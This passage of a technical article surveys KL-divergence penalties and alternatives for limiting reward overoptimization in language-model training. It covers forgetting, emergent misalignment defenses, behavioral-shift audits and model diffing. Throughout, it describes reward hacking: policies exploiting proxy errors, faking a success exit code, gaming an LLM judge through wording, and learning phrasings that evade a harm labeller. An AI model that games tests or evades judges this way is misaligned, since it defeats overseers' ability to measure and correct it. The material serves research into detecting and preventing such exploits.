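A KL budget much above ln(pM) therefore cannot improve the true reward further, but it still lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons at most 5.2. This 500-fold increase in data raises the useful KL budget by only about 6 nats.

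Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped but could not describe the relationship cleanly. To test their formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest gold reward reached by optimizing against each proxy grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, was between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse, but for the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fit about equally well. The team used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the result still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

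Later evidence supports the square root in Gao and colleagues' formula more than the rest of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's preferences, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the data support the square root without favoring the logarithm.

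The same paper found that models with a small KL budget, like models with fewer parameters, relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length. A tight budget may therefore lead models to learn crude ways of raising the score.

### What 10 nats means depends on the method

Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and more to overoptimize. Best-of-n changes a response's probability according to its score alone, so all of its KL comes from shifting probability toward higher-scoring responses. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the previous one, and many of the changes that add to its KL, such as changes in wording, may not affect the score. Without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

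When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that researchers should not use KL to compare how strongly different algorithms have optimized. For example, if a developer found that the gold reward peaked at 5 nats with best-of-n, stopping a reinforcement-learning run at 5 nats would be much too early.

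Gao and colleagues also compared runs with different KL penalties. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, whatever the penalty coefficient. A penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping it early would have done. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the apparent and the true improvement. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning runs. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and their algorithm already limited how far each update could move from a recent version of the policy.

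KL was a useful measurement in these runs. A developer who knew the curve could use it to decide when to stop training, but penalizing KL did not improve the policy at the point where training stopped.

### Forgetting old skills

Training a model on a new task often damages its performance on others, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence predicts how much a model will forget, even when measured only on prompts from the new task. A developer could therefore estimate the damage without testing every old skill.

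The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and others used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old performance as they learned the new task, while fine-tuned models lost more of it the better they did on the new task. A robot-control model showed a similar difference.

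To study the cause, the team built a version small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. Many different sets of answers were therefore equally correct, and some were much closer to the network's original answers than others.

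Forgetting of the clothing task followed the same curve as a function of KL for both training methods, with an R² of 0.96. Changes in the network's weights tracked forgetting less closely, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58, as did changes in its internal activations, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.55. For the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

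Longer or more aggressive training could increase both KL and forgetting, which would explain the correlation. An intervention in the digit task is better evidence that KL matters. The team calculated which correct answers were closest to the original network's predictions and fine-tuned a network on them. This network forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore came from training on answers far from what the original network would have produced, not from supervised training itself.

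This also explains the advantage of reinforcement learning, which trains on the policy's own responses and mostly makes some of them more common. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the policy that always earns the reward and is otherwise as close as possible in KL to the reference model. A neural network doesn't strictly meet those conditions. Hacks make up the same share of that policy's answers as of the reference model's accepted answers, as in the theory that Li and colleagues tested.

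### The direction of the divergence

*RL's Razor* measures KL(reference ‖ policy), which averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the usual penalty is KL(policy ‖ reference). Measuring KL(reference ‖ policy) makes sense for forgetting because it grows quickly when the policy stops doing something the reference model often did. If a behavior falls from 10% of responses to 0.1%, KL(reference ‖ policy) is at least 0.37 nats, while KL(policy ‖ reference) is at least 0.10.

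The penalty's direction is better for detecting a new exploit, and the direction that best predicted forgetting is poor at it. If a behavior rises from one in 1,000 responses to half of them, the divergence must be at least 2.8 nats in the penalty's direction but can be as low as 0.69 in the other. In the digit task, the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, so a developer who already logs it could use it for both purposes with little loss of accuracy.

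### A weaker correlation in other experiments

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. But the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). They pooled models, methods and tasks to calculate it, and used the same direction of KL as Shenfeld and colleagues.

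Some of their results for the smaller model in each family show where the prediction fails. The numbers after each method are its KL divergence and, in brackets, its average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Fine-tuned on its own correct answers | Fine-tuned on a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 52.4 (6.9) | 61.1 (26.2) | 2.6 (1.6) |
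| Llama, general knowledge | 39.3 (34.6) | 48.4 (28.9) | 4.1 (0.3) |
| Llama, arithmetic | 796.7 (25.3) | 1254.7 (24.2) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen, following instructions | 25.0 (3.0) | 47.8 (6.2) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 3.0 (14.0) | 9.2 (11.9) | 0.4 (0.5) |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 896.1 (19.5) | 846.6 (29.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

In every row, reinforcement learning had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But of the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. KL values from different tasks are even harder to compare. On arithmetic, reinforcement learning gave Llama a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while on general knowledge, fine-tuning gave Qwen a KL of 3.0 and a 14-point loss.

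Chen and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same, except for the Llama models on the instruction-following task. They attribute that balance to training on the policy's own responses rather than to the penalty. This is compatible with the account in *RL's Razor*, in which such training keeps KL low without a penalty.

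*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a direct counterexample. Its model trained by reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence than the fine-tuned model but retained more of an earlier task. It also preserved more of the internal components that had carried out that task. KL therefore isn't a universal measure of damage, and it seems most reliable for comparing runs that share a task and set-up.

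### Measuring divergence on other prompts

Training on a new task can cause bad behavior elsewhere, in the same way that it can cause forgetting. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A KL penalty computed on the coding prompts mainly penalizes the model for learning what the new data teach, while one computed on other prompts, chosen to represent the behavior the developer wants to preserve, penalizes the spread to other subjects.

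In principle, such a penalty can be strict without blocking the new task. By Pinsker's inequality, limiting KL divergence to 0.02 nats per response on each chosen prompt would keep every behavior on those prompts within 10 percentage points of its old rate, however much the model changes on code, but would guarantee nothing about other prompts.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared KL regularization toward a safe reference model with four other defenses. They judged each one by whether it prevented broad misalignment and whether the model could still learn its task and write coherently. The best defense overall added examples from a general instruction dataset to the training data, chosen by how much more probable they were under an aligned model than under a misaligned one. Like KL regularization, this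 method compares token probabilities, but it uses them to select training data rather than to limit how far the model can diverge from a reference.

Stopping training early may also help. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. When they fine-tuned models on medical data instead, early stopping kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases. Limiting KL would serve a similar purpose only if the harmful change came late in a run, when the divergence was already large.

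### A few tokens that carry the improvement

Measuring divergence at each position can show where in a response a model has changed. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. The team compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in responses the trained model had written.

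The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. Large differences were most common near the start of a response, with a smaller rise at the end, but they occurred throughout individual responses.

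To find out whether these positions mattered, the team generated text with one model but took the next token from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They tested the mixtures on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with 32 responses per problem. The table counts only substitutions that changed the token.

| Test and trained model | Tokens inserted into the base model's response | Base model's accuracy | Tokens reverted in the trained model's response | Trained model's accuracy |
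|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 | 5% to over 33% | 181 | 32% to under 4.5% |

Inserting 38 SimpleRL tokens per response, about 4%, into the base model's output was enough to recover the whole improvement on AIME 2024, and reverting 29 was enough to undo it. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more substitutions, so no single token was responsible. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 inserted tokens did slightly better than SimpleRL.

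The base model received help beyond the 38 tokens themselves. The procedure ran the trained model at every position to find where the two models disagreed, so the choice of positions also carried information. But the experiments in both directions show that the improvement depended on a small share of the tokens.

Such a change would barely affect the average. If two models disagreed completely at 38 positions out of 1,000 and agreed everywhere else, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 0.026 nats. A slight change of style at every position could produce the same mean. A chart of the divergence at each position would distinguish these two cases, and it would also show that the silent teacher used most of its budget in the first few replies.

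Someone would still have to judge the changes at those positions, because the changes here were wanted but a harmful change could have the same pattern. Reading the tokens may not be enough, since most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable. Even where the models differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although the models barely differed at most of its appearances.

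The Jensen–Shannon divergence also barely reflects how unlikely a token was before training. If training makes a token certain, the divergence is about 0.69 nats whether the base model chose that token once in 1,000 times or once in a million. KL would be 6.9 nats in the first case and 13.8 in the second. A developer looking for exploits would do better to use either measure to find the positions, then examine the log probability ratios there.

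### Broad changes and single exploits

KL predicted quality and forgetting when the result came from many small changes. The average gold reward depends on thousands of responses to varied prompts, and a model's old skills depend on network features that many tasks share. When one training method keeps changing a model in the same way, these changes tend to grow together, and KL can serve as a proxy for the amount of training. The curve relating KL to the result has to be refitted for each method and reward model.

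An exploit can break the pattern because its consequences don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a harm occurs in one of every million reference responses, and a response scores 1 if it contains the harm and 0 otherwise. The score's standard deviation under the reference model is 0.001. A policy can make the harm certain with 13.8 nats, which raises the average score by 1,000 standard deviations. For a bell-shaped quantity, the same 13.8 nats could raise the average by at most 5.3 standard deviations. A developer who extrapolated from ordinary variation in quality would underestimate the possible harm by a factor of about 190.

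Gao and colleagues recognized this limit in their own measure, noting that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change a policy's behavior substantially within a small KL budget, and that other changes could use up KL without affecting either reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the point more formally. A larger distance allows larger evaluator errors to affect the result, but a policy may also move far in a direction where the evaluator is accurate, or barely move and concentrate on an exploit near its starting point. Distance alone therefore cannot rank methods by their vulnerability to reward hacking.

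Wahi's example comes from a production system in which an optimizer revised the model's prompt but not its weights. One revision made the model adopt vocabulary that a language-model judge was more likely to pass. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which requires a divergence of at least 0.72 nats, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

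## Penalties on changes of meaning and of labelled behavior

KL divergence treats tokens as unrelated symbols. Suppose the reference model completes "The film was" with "good" 80% of the time, "great" 10% and "bad" 10%. One policy shifts 50 percentage points of probability from "good" to "great", and another shifts the same amount from "good" to "bad". Both diverge from the reference by 0.78 nats, because KL depends only on the probabilities before and after the change, which are the same in both cases.

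A Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves, using a chosen distance between every pair of tokens. Each move contributes the amount of probability moved times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If "great" is 0.1 away from "good", moving half the probability from "good" to "great" contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If "bad" is 1 away from "good", moving half the probability to "bad" instead contributes 0.5.

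*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with this distance. It calculates the distances between tokens from the reference model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Tokens that play similar roles in text tend to have similar embeddings.

### From a distance to a penalty on each token

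An exact calculation would have to consider every pair of tokens in the vocabulary at every position in a response. The team uses the Sinkhorn approximation, which adds a small bonus for spreading the moves over many pairs. The amount that the best plan moves between policy token i and reference token j then has the form

uᵢ × exp(−λ cᵢⱼ) × vⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two tokens, and a larger λ brings the result closer to the exact distance. The software starts with every u and v at 1. It adjusts the u's so that the amounts for each i add up to the policy's probability for that token, then the v's so that the amounts for each j add up to the reference's, and repeats. From the result it computes a price for each token,

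φᵢ = ln(uᵢ) / λ,

and subtracts β times the price of the chosen token from the reward. Standard reinforcement learning does the rest. (The published algorithm has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, which contradicts the paper's own derivation. The penalty rose with KL in the experiments, so the slip is probably in the text and not in the code.)

The penalties on individual tokens are correct for comparing the tokens available at one position. But the paper drops a term as constant when it actually varies with the preceding text, so the penalties only partly reflect how an early token changes the distances later in the response.

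Two shortcuts keep the calculation fast. The software allows moves only between a token and its 512 nearest neighbors. It also handles only the chosen token and the 128 most likely tokens under each model individually, and groups the rest together. Training took about 2.5% longer than with KL, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

### Win rates against a KL penalty

The main experiments trained Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model. The team tried eight values of β for each method and kept the best. GPT-4o then compared the responses in pairs. The table shows the share of comparisons that each penalty won against the usual KL penalty.

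| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| χ² | 54.0% | 34.4% |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 30.4% | 52.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.4% | 42.4% |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% |
| KL(reference ‖ policy) | 4.0% | 56.4% |

Each figure rests on five samples of 50 prompts, so the margin of error is about 6 points, not counting differences between training runs. The Wasserstein penalty's lead on the 2-billion-parameter model is probably real for these runs, but it was smaller in other tests. Its win rate was 56.0% with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on dialogue and 53.2% with Gemma-7B on summaries, the latter being hard to tell from an even split. On 5,000 programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.79% with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32% with KL, a difference of about 24 problems.

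It is less clear that the gain came from measuring meaning. Running the Sinkhorn adjustment for 30 rounds instead of 10 should bring the penalty closer to the intended distance, but the win rate on summaries fell from 60.8% to 53.6%, though some of that fall may be noise. Na and colleagues also used BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, to check whether responses with a small penalty were similar in meaning to the reference model's responses. The correlation for the Wasserstein penalty was 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. Even the Wasserstein penalty accounted for less than 5% of the variation in similarity.

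The paper reports no measure of reward hacking, such as a count of exploits or a curve of proxy reward against an independent reward during training. In the dialogue task, GPT-4o was instructed to judge only which response was more helpful, so a policy that had become more flattering or more willing to assist with something harmful could have won.

### Whether token distances would stop an exploit

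The Wasserstein penalty still depends on distances between tokens, so it can be small even when an edit reverses the meaning of a sentence or defeats a test. "Good" and "bad" appear in many of the same contexts, so their embeddings may be closer than the example above assumed. One of the coding exploits ends the program with the exit code for success, which differs from a code for failure by a single digit. If the embeddings of the two digits are close, the penalty for falsely signaling success is small.

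A change of wording can add far more KL than a decision to cheat, so a penalty that mostly ignored wording would let a developer raise β and penalize cheating more heavily without making the prose stiff. This works only if the distance also increases when the policy cheats. Otherwise, the policy can move further from the reference model for the same penalty. After scaling each penalty by its chosen β, Na and colleagues found that the Wasserstein penalty rose about 0.58 times as fast as the KL penalty, and they describe it as more lenient.

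A Wasserstein penalty also hardly depends on how rare a behavior was. Suppose a behavior lies at a distance of 1 from everything else and becomes certain. The penalty is 0.999 if the reference did it once in 1,000 times, and 0.999999 if it did it once in a million. The KL divergence would be 6.9 nats in the first case and 13.8 in the second.

The effect is clearer at the optimum. For a single choice under the exact distance, the best policy takes the probability that the reference gives to each option i and moves it to whichever option j has the highest value of

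r(j) − β × c(i, j).

An option that earns 1 point more than every alternative takes all the probability if its distance from each of them is below 1/β. At the β of 0.05 that the team used for summaries, only a distance above 20 would prevent this, and the option's probability under the reference has no influence. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.1, an option with the same advantage reaches 96% if it began at one in 1,000 but only 2.2% if it began at one in a million. The Sinkhorn bonus softens the all-or-nothing choice slightly without restoring the dependence on rarity. (The truncations make the penalty used in training differ from this idealized one.)

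Na and colleagues count it as an advantage that their distance stays finite when the reference gives an option zero probability, and this probably does make training more stable. But it also means a policy can do things the reference would never do, which an infinite KL divergence rules out. Rare exploits would still be hard for training to discover, but the penalty would do little to restrain an exploit once training found it.

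### Similarity between whole responses

A comparison of complete responses avoids some of the trouble with single tokens, since a reader of the whole text can see what a negation does to it. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, applied this idea to best-of-n selection. Their method, MBR-BoN, draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest value of

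reward + β × (average similarity to the n responses).

A second network converts each response into an embedding, and the angle between two embeddings determines how similar the responses are. The paper's example is "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it.", which have nearly the same embedding but count as different outputs under KL. Jinnai and colleagues prove that the response with the highest average similarity also has the smallest Wasserstein distance to the whole sample. The added term therefore favors typical responses.

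They tested the method with two language models on one set of general instructions and two sets of conversations, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used three reward models as proxies and a more accurate one, Eurus, as the gold standard. The proxies' rankings of responses correlated only loosely with Eurus's (0.32 to 0.40). With up to 128 responses per prompt, MBR-BoN usually achieved a higher gold score and a lower proxy score than ordinary best-of-n, as a defense against over-optimization should. When the proxy agreed closely with the gold standard (a correlation of 0.66 in one pairing), the method had little or no advantage. They used gold scores to help choose β, though about ten examples were enough to find a good value. They did not check the results with human raters.

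A version that used KL instead of similarity improved only marginally on ordinary best-of-n. This is limited evidence about KL in reinforcement learning, because the KL version calculates, for each candidate, the divergence of an imaginary policy that always gives that exact response, which is −ln π₀(y). For one question about actors, this averaged 1,854 nats over 128 responses and ranged from 627 to 5,870. The selection procedure itself can diverge from the reference by at most 3.9 nats at n = 128. The imaginary policy's divergence depends mainly on the response's length and predictability, so penalizing it favors short, predictable text.

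Jinnai and colleagues also found that a response's log probability had a correlation of at most 0.10 with its distance from the center of the sample in embedding space, while average similarity had correlations of −0.56 to −0.85. The stronger correlations are partly expected, because average similarity and distance are computed from the same embeddings. But the weak correlation for log probability supports the view that probability and meaning are separate.

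How much would this restrain a harmful behavior? Suppose two responses have a similarity of s when they agree on whether to show the behavior and a lower similarity, t, when they don't. If a share q of the sample shows it, those responses have a lower average similarity than the others by

(1 − 2q) × (s − t).

With s at 0.9 and t at 0.6, the difference is 0.27 for a behavior in 5% of responses and 0.30 for an extremely rare one, so rarity again has little effect. The difference is zero when the behavior appears in half of responses (q = 50%), and above that the similarity term favors the behavior. A reference model that already gives in to mistaken users more than half the time would therefore get no correction from this method. If an exploit changes one line of a long program, the embedding may hardly change, so s and t would be nearly equal and the term would have almost no effect.

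### Checking several scales at once

Another proposal is to check whether a policy's output looks normal at several scales, from individual tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. The idea comes from defenses against images altered slightly to fool a classifier. It might help in cases like the simulated teacher, where each blank reply after the first few looked normal token by token, but a summary such as "the teacher ignores the student" would look abnormal.

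A KL limit on whole responses also limits the KL divergence of their summaries, by the data-processing inequality, but a separate limit on the summaries can be much tighter. A policy might be allowed 20 nats for its conversations but only 0.02 nats for one-line summaries of them. The tighter limit would keep every kind of summary within 10 percentage points of its old frequency while leaving the wording of the conversations free to change.

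The probability of a summary is hard to measure because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the conversations that fit it, whereas a language model directly gives only the probability of each token. A developer would have to sample many conversations from both models and compare the results. The proposal also assumes that strange behavior produces improbable summaries, and no one appears to have tested this.

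### Weighing changes by their harm

A label such as "contains a false agreement" is the shortest summary of all. A behavioral distance compares how often two models earn each label. The developer gives both models the same prompts, labels the responses, and adds up the differences in rates, each multiplied by a weight for how much it matters:

distance = Σ wₖ × |pₖ − qₖ|, summing over the labelled behaviors k,

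where pₖ is the policy's rate and qₖ is the reference's. For an agent, the labels can describe the files or bookings it leaves behind, much as an occupancy measure would.

Unlike KL, a weighted distance can account for how much each behavior matters. If the developer gives a stock compliment a weight of 1 and agreement with a false belief a weight of 100, raising each from 5% to 90% of responses gives distances of 0.85 and 85. Someone has to choose these weights, and people will disagree about them, but using KL is also a choice, because it treats the two behaviors alike. A developer who cares only about harm can ignore decreases, so that the distance doesn't grow when a policy stops agreeing with false beliefs.

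KL can also compare distributions of labels. *View From Above* (2024) computes it between distributions of outcomes instead of tokens, and reports a shift when the KL is not zero and two standard significance tests both give p-values of 0.05 or less. Two finite samples nearly always differ a little, so the result depends almost entirely on the significance tests.

### A test for whether behavior has shifted

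A significance test planned for a fixed number of responses can mislead someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they seem convincing. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that allows repeated checking and stopping at any time. A scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small network then bets on how the scores of the old and new models differ, starting with a wealth of 1 that grows when its bets are right and shrinks when they are wrong. The test reports a shift if the wealth reaches 20. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy can increase its wealth on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

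A simple bet shows how many prompts this takes. Suppose the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 whenever only the new model's response is toxic and halves whenever only the old model's is. Eight cases of new toxicity, and none of the reverse, multiply the starting wealth by 25.6. If the new model is toxic in 10% of responses and the old one never is, eight cases take about 80 prompts on average. If the new model is toxic in one response in 10,000, they take about 80,000, and any sampling method has the same difficulty with rare behavior.

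The test also has a tolerance, ε. After each pair of responses, the test divides the bettor's wealth by exp(ε), so the bettor profits only if the distance between the two sets of scores is larger than ε. This distance is in the same family as the Wasserstein distance, but it compares behavior scores rather than tokens.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open-weight chat models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each. With Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of attempts, using at most 2,000 responses per model. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

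They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, all of which made it more toxic. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately tuned to refuse less. The test identified all five versions when they set the tolerance to the difference that new sampling settings alone produced. In a separate comparison of translation quality between Llama 3 and a multilingual model, 100 samples were nearly always enough.

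The test uses only hundreds of prompts, so developers can run it after every update. But it needs a scoring function, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a good one for deception or deliberate underperformance, and that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only with a particular trigger. The chatbot that misbehaved only with gullible users would pass unless the prompts included such users.

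### Searching for differences without a list

A list of labels omits any behavior its writer did not think of. A KL limit has faults, but a small enough one constrains every behavior at once. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare two models without deciding in advance which behaviors to count.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. Both start with 1,000 real user prompts and each model's response to each prompt. In one method, a language model describes the differences within each pair of responses, and the method then groups similar descriptions and condenses each group into a hypothesis such as "Model A uses more tables." The other uses a separate network, trained to detect recurring features of text, to find features that appear more often in one model's responses. A language-model judge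 then checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

One pair consisted of a Qwen model and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods showed that the copy gave harmful advice. In the language-model method, this hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. The same method also showed that the copy made up more facts and gave far shorter responses, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

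Both methods failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. They reported shorter and more repetitive answers, which were side effects of the fine-tuning. The assumption showed when the team asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 ordinary prompts seemed likely to reveal it. The team drew 200 more responses to each of those 57 prompts from both models, and the judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of the responses, with no significant difference between the models.

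Kempf and colleagues also tried using KL to direct the search. They compared a released version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview, and looked for positions where the KL between the two models' next-token distributions was high relative to how uncertain the models were. At each one, they had both models continue the text 20 times and asked a judge what differed. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether the model set off equations with one dollar sign or two, and whether it used headings or bold type. The two releases may differ mostly in style, so this is weak evidence about what KL would find in a pair with a dangerous difference. The search by description found somewhat broader changes in the same pair, such as the released version's more narrative style.

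Tables appeared in 0.7% of the released version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. By the formula for minimum KL, that change requires at least 0.29 nats. If a model's rate of harmful advice rose from 0.1% to 3.4%, the minimum would be 0.09 nats. A developer who ranked these two changes by KL would look at the tables first.

Software that groups token probabilities by context can reveal differences between models that an average over a whole collection of text hides. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for groups of words that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were" or exclamation marks after emotional statements. These are differences in how well the models predict text, and someone still has to judge whether any of them matters.

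Examining a model's internal activations might reveal a tendency that its responses seldom show. *Crosscoders* are networks that learn a shared set of features from two models' activations, which lets researchers look for features that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends them for discovering "unknown unknowns" in new models, and says that researchers must then validate what they find by other means. It does not claim that crosscoders find every difference. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the hidden assumption about gender.

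### The labeller as a penalty and as a check

If a developer subtracts reward during training for every response a labeller marks as harmful, the policy can gain reward by exploiting the labeller's mistakes. In the Gemma experiment, for example, two travel articles both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one of them as assuming a female reader. Training against a judge like this could teach a policy which phrasings avoid the label.

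Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses show some harm, the labeller catches 90% of these, the proxy reward mistakenly gives a harmful response 1 extra point, and β is 0.1. The table compares the penalized optimum when the developer keeps the labeller out of training with the optimum when training subtracts 2 points for each response the labeller catches.

| Use of the labeller | True rate of harm | Rate the labeller reports |
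|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 1% | 0.9% |
| As a check after training | 99.6% | 90% |
| As a penalty during training | 96% | almost 0% |

The penalty removes the harmful responses that the labeller detects, but training multiplies the odds of those it misses by about 22,000. The true rate of harmful responses would stay at 1% only if the labeller missed no more than about one in 22,000 of the reference model's harmful responses. If the same imperfect labeller had been used as a check, it would have given an unmistakable warning.

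This is a worst case, because it assumes that training can find and repeat whatever the labeller misses. Penalties for detected hacks did reduce hacking in *Countdown-Code* and *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, where software checked a definite fact about a program. A judge that decides whether a reply is manipulative is much easier to fool. The optimizer in Wahi's example learned to get good ratings from a language-model judge by changing only a prompt.

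A check after training can reject a model but cannot improve it. If a long, expensive run fails the check, the developer will want to change something and try again, and each attempt selects for models that satisfy the labeller. A developer who trains 16 versions and releases the one with the best labelled record is applying best-of-n to the check. This makes any particular failure at most 16 times as likely as in a single run. That selection pressure is far weaker than the pressure from training, but it grows with every retry. A second labeller that misses different failures, and that the developer uses only before release, would stay useful for longer.
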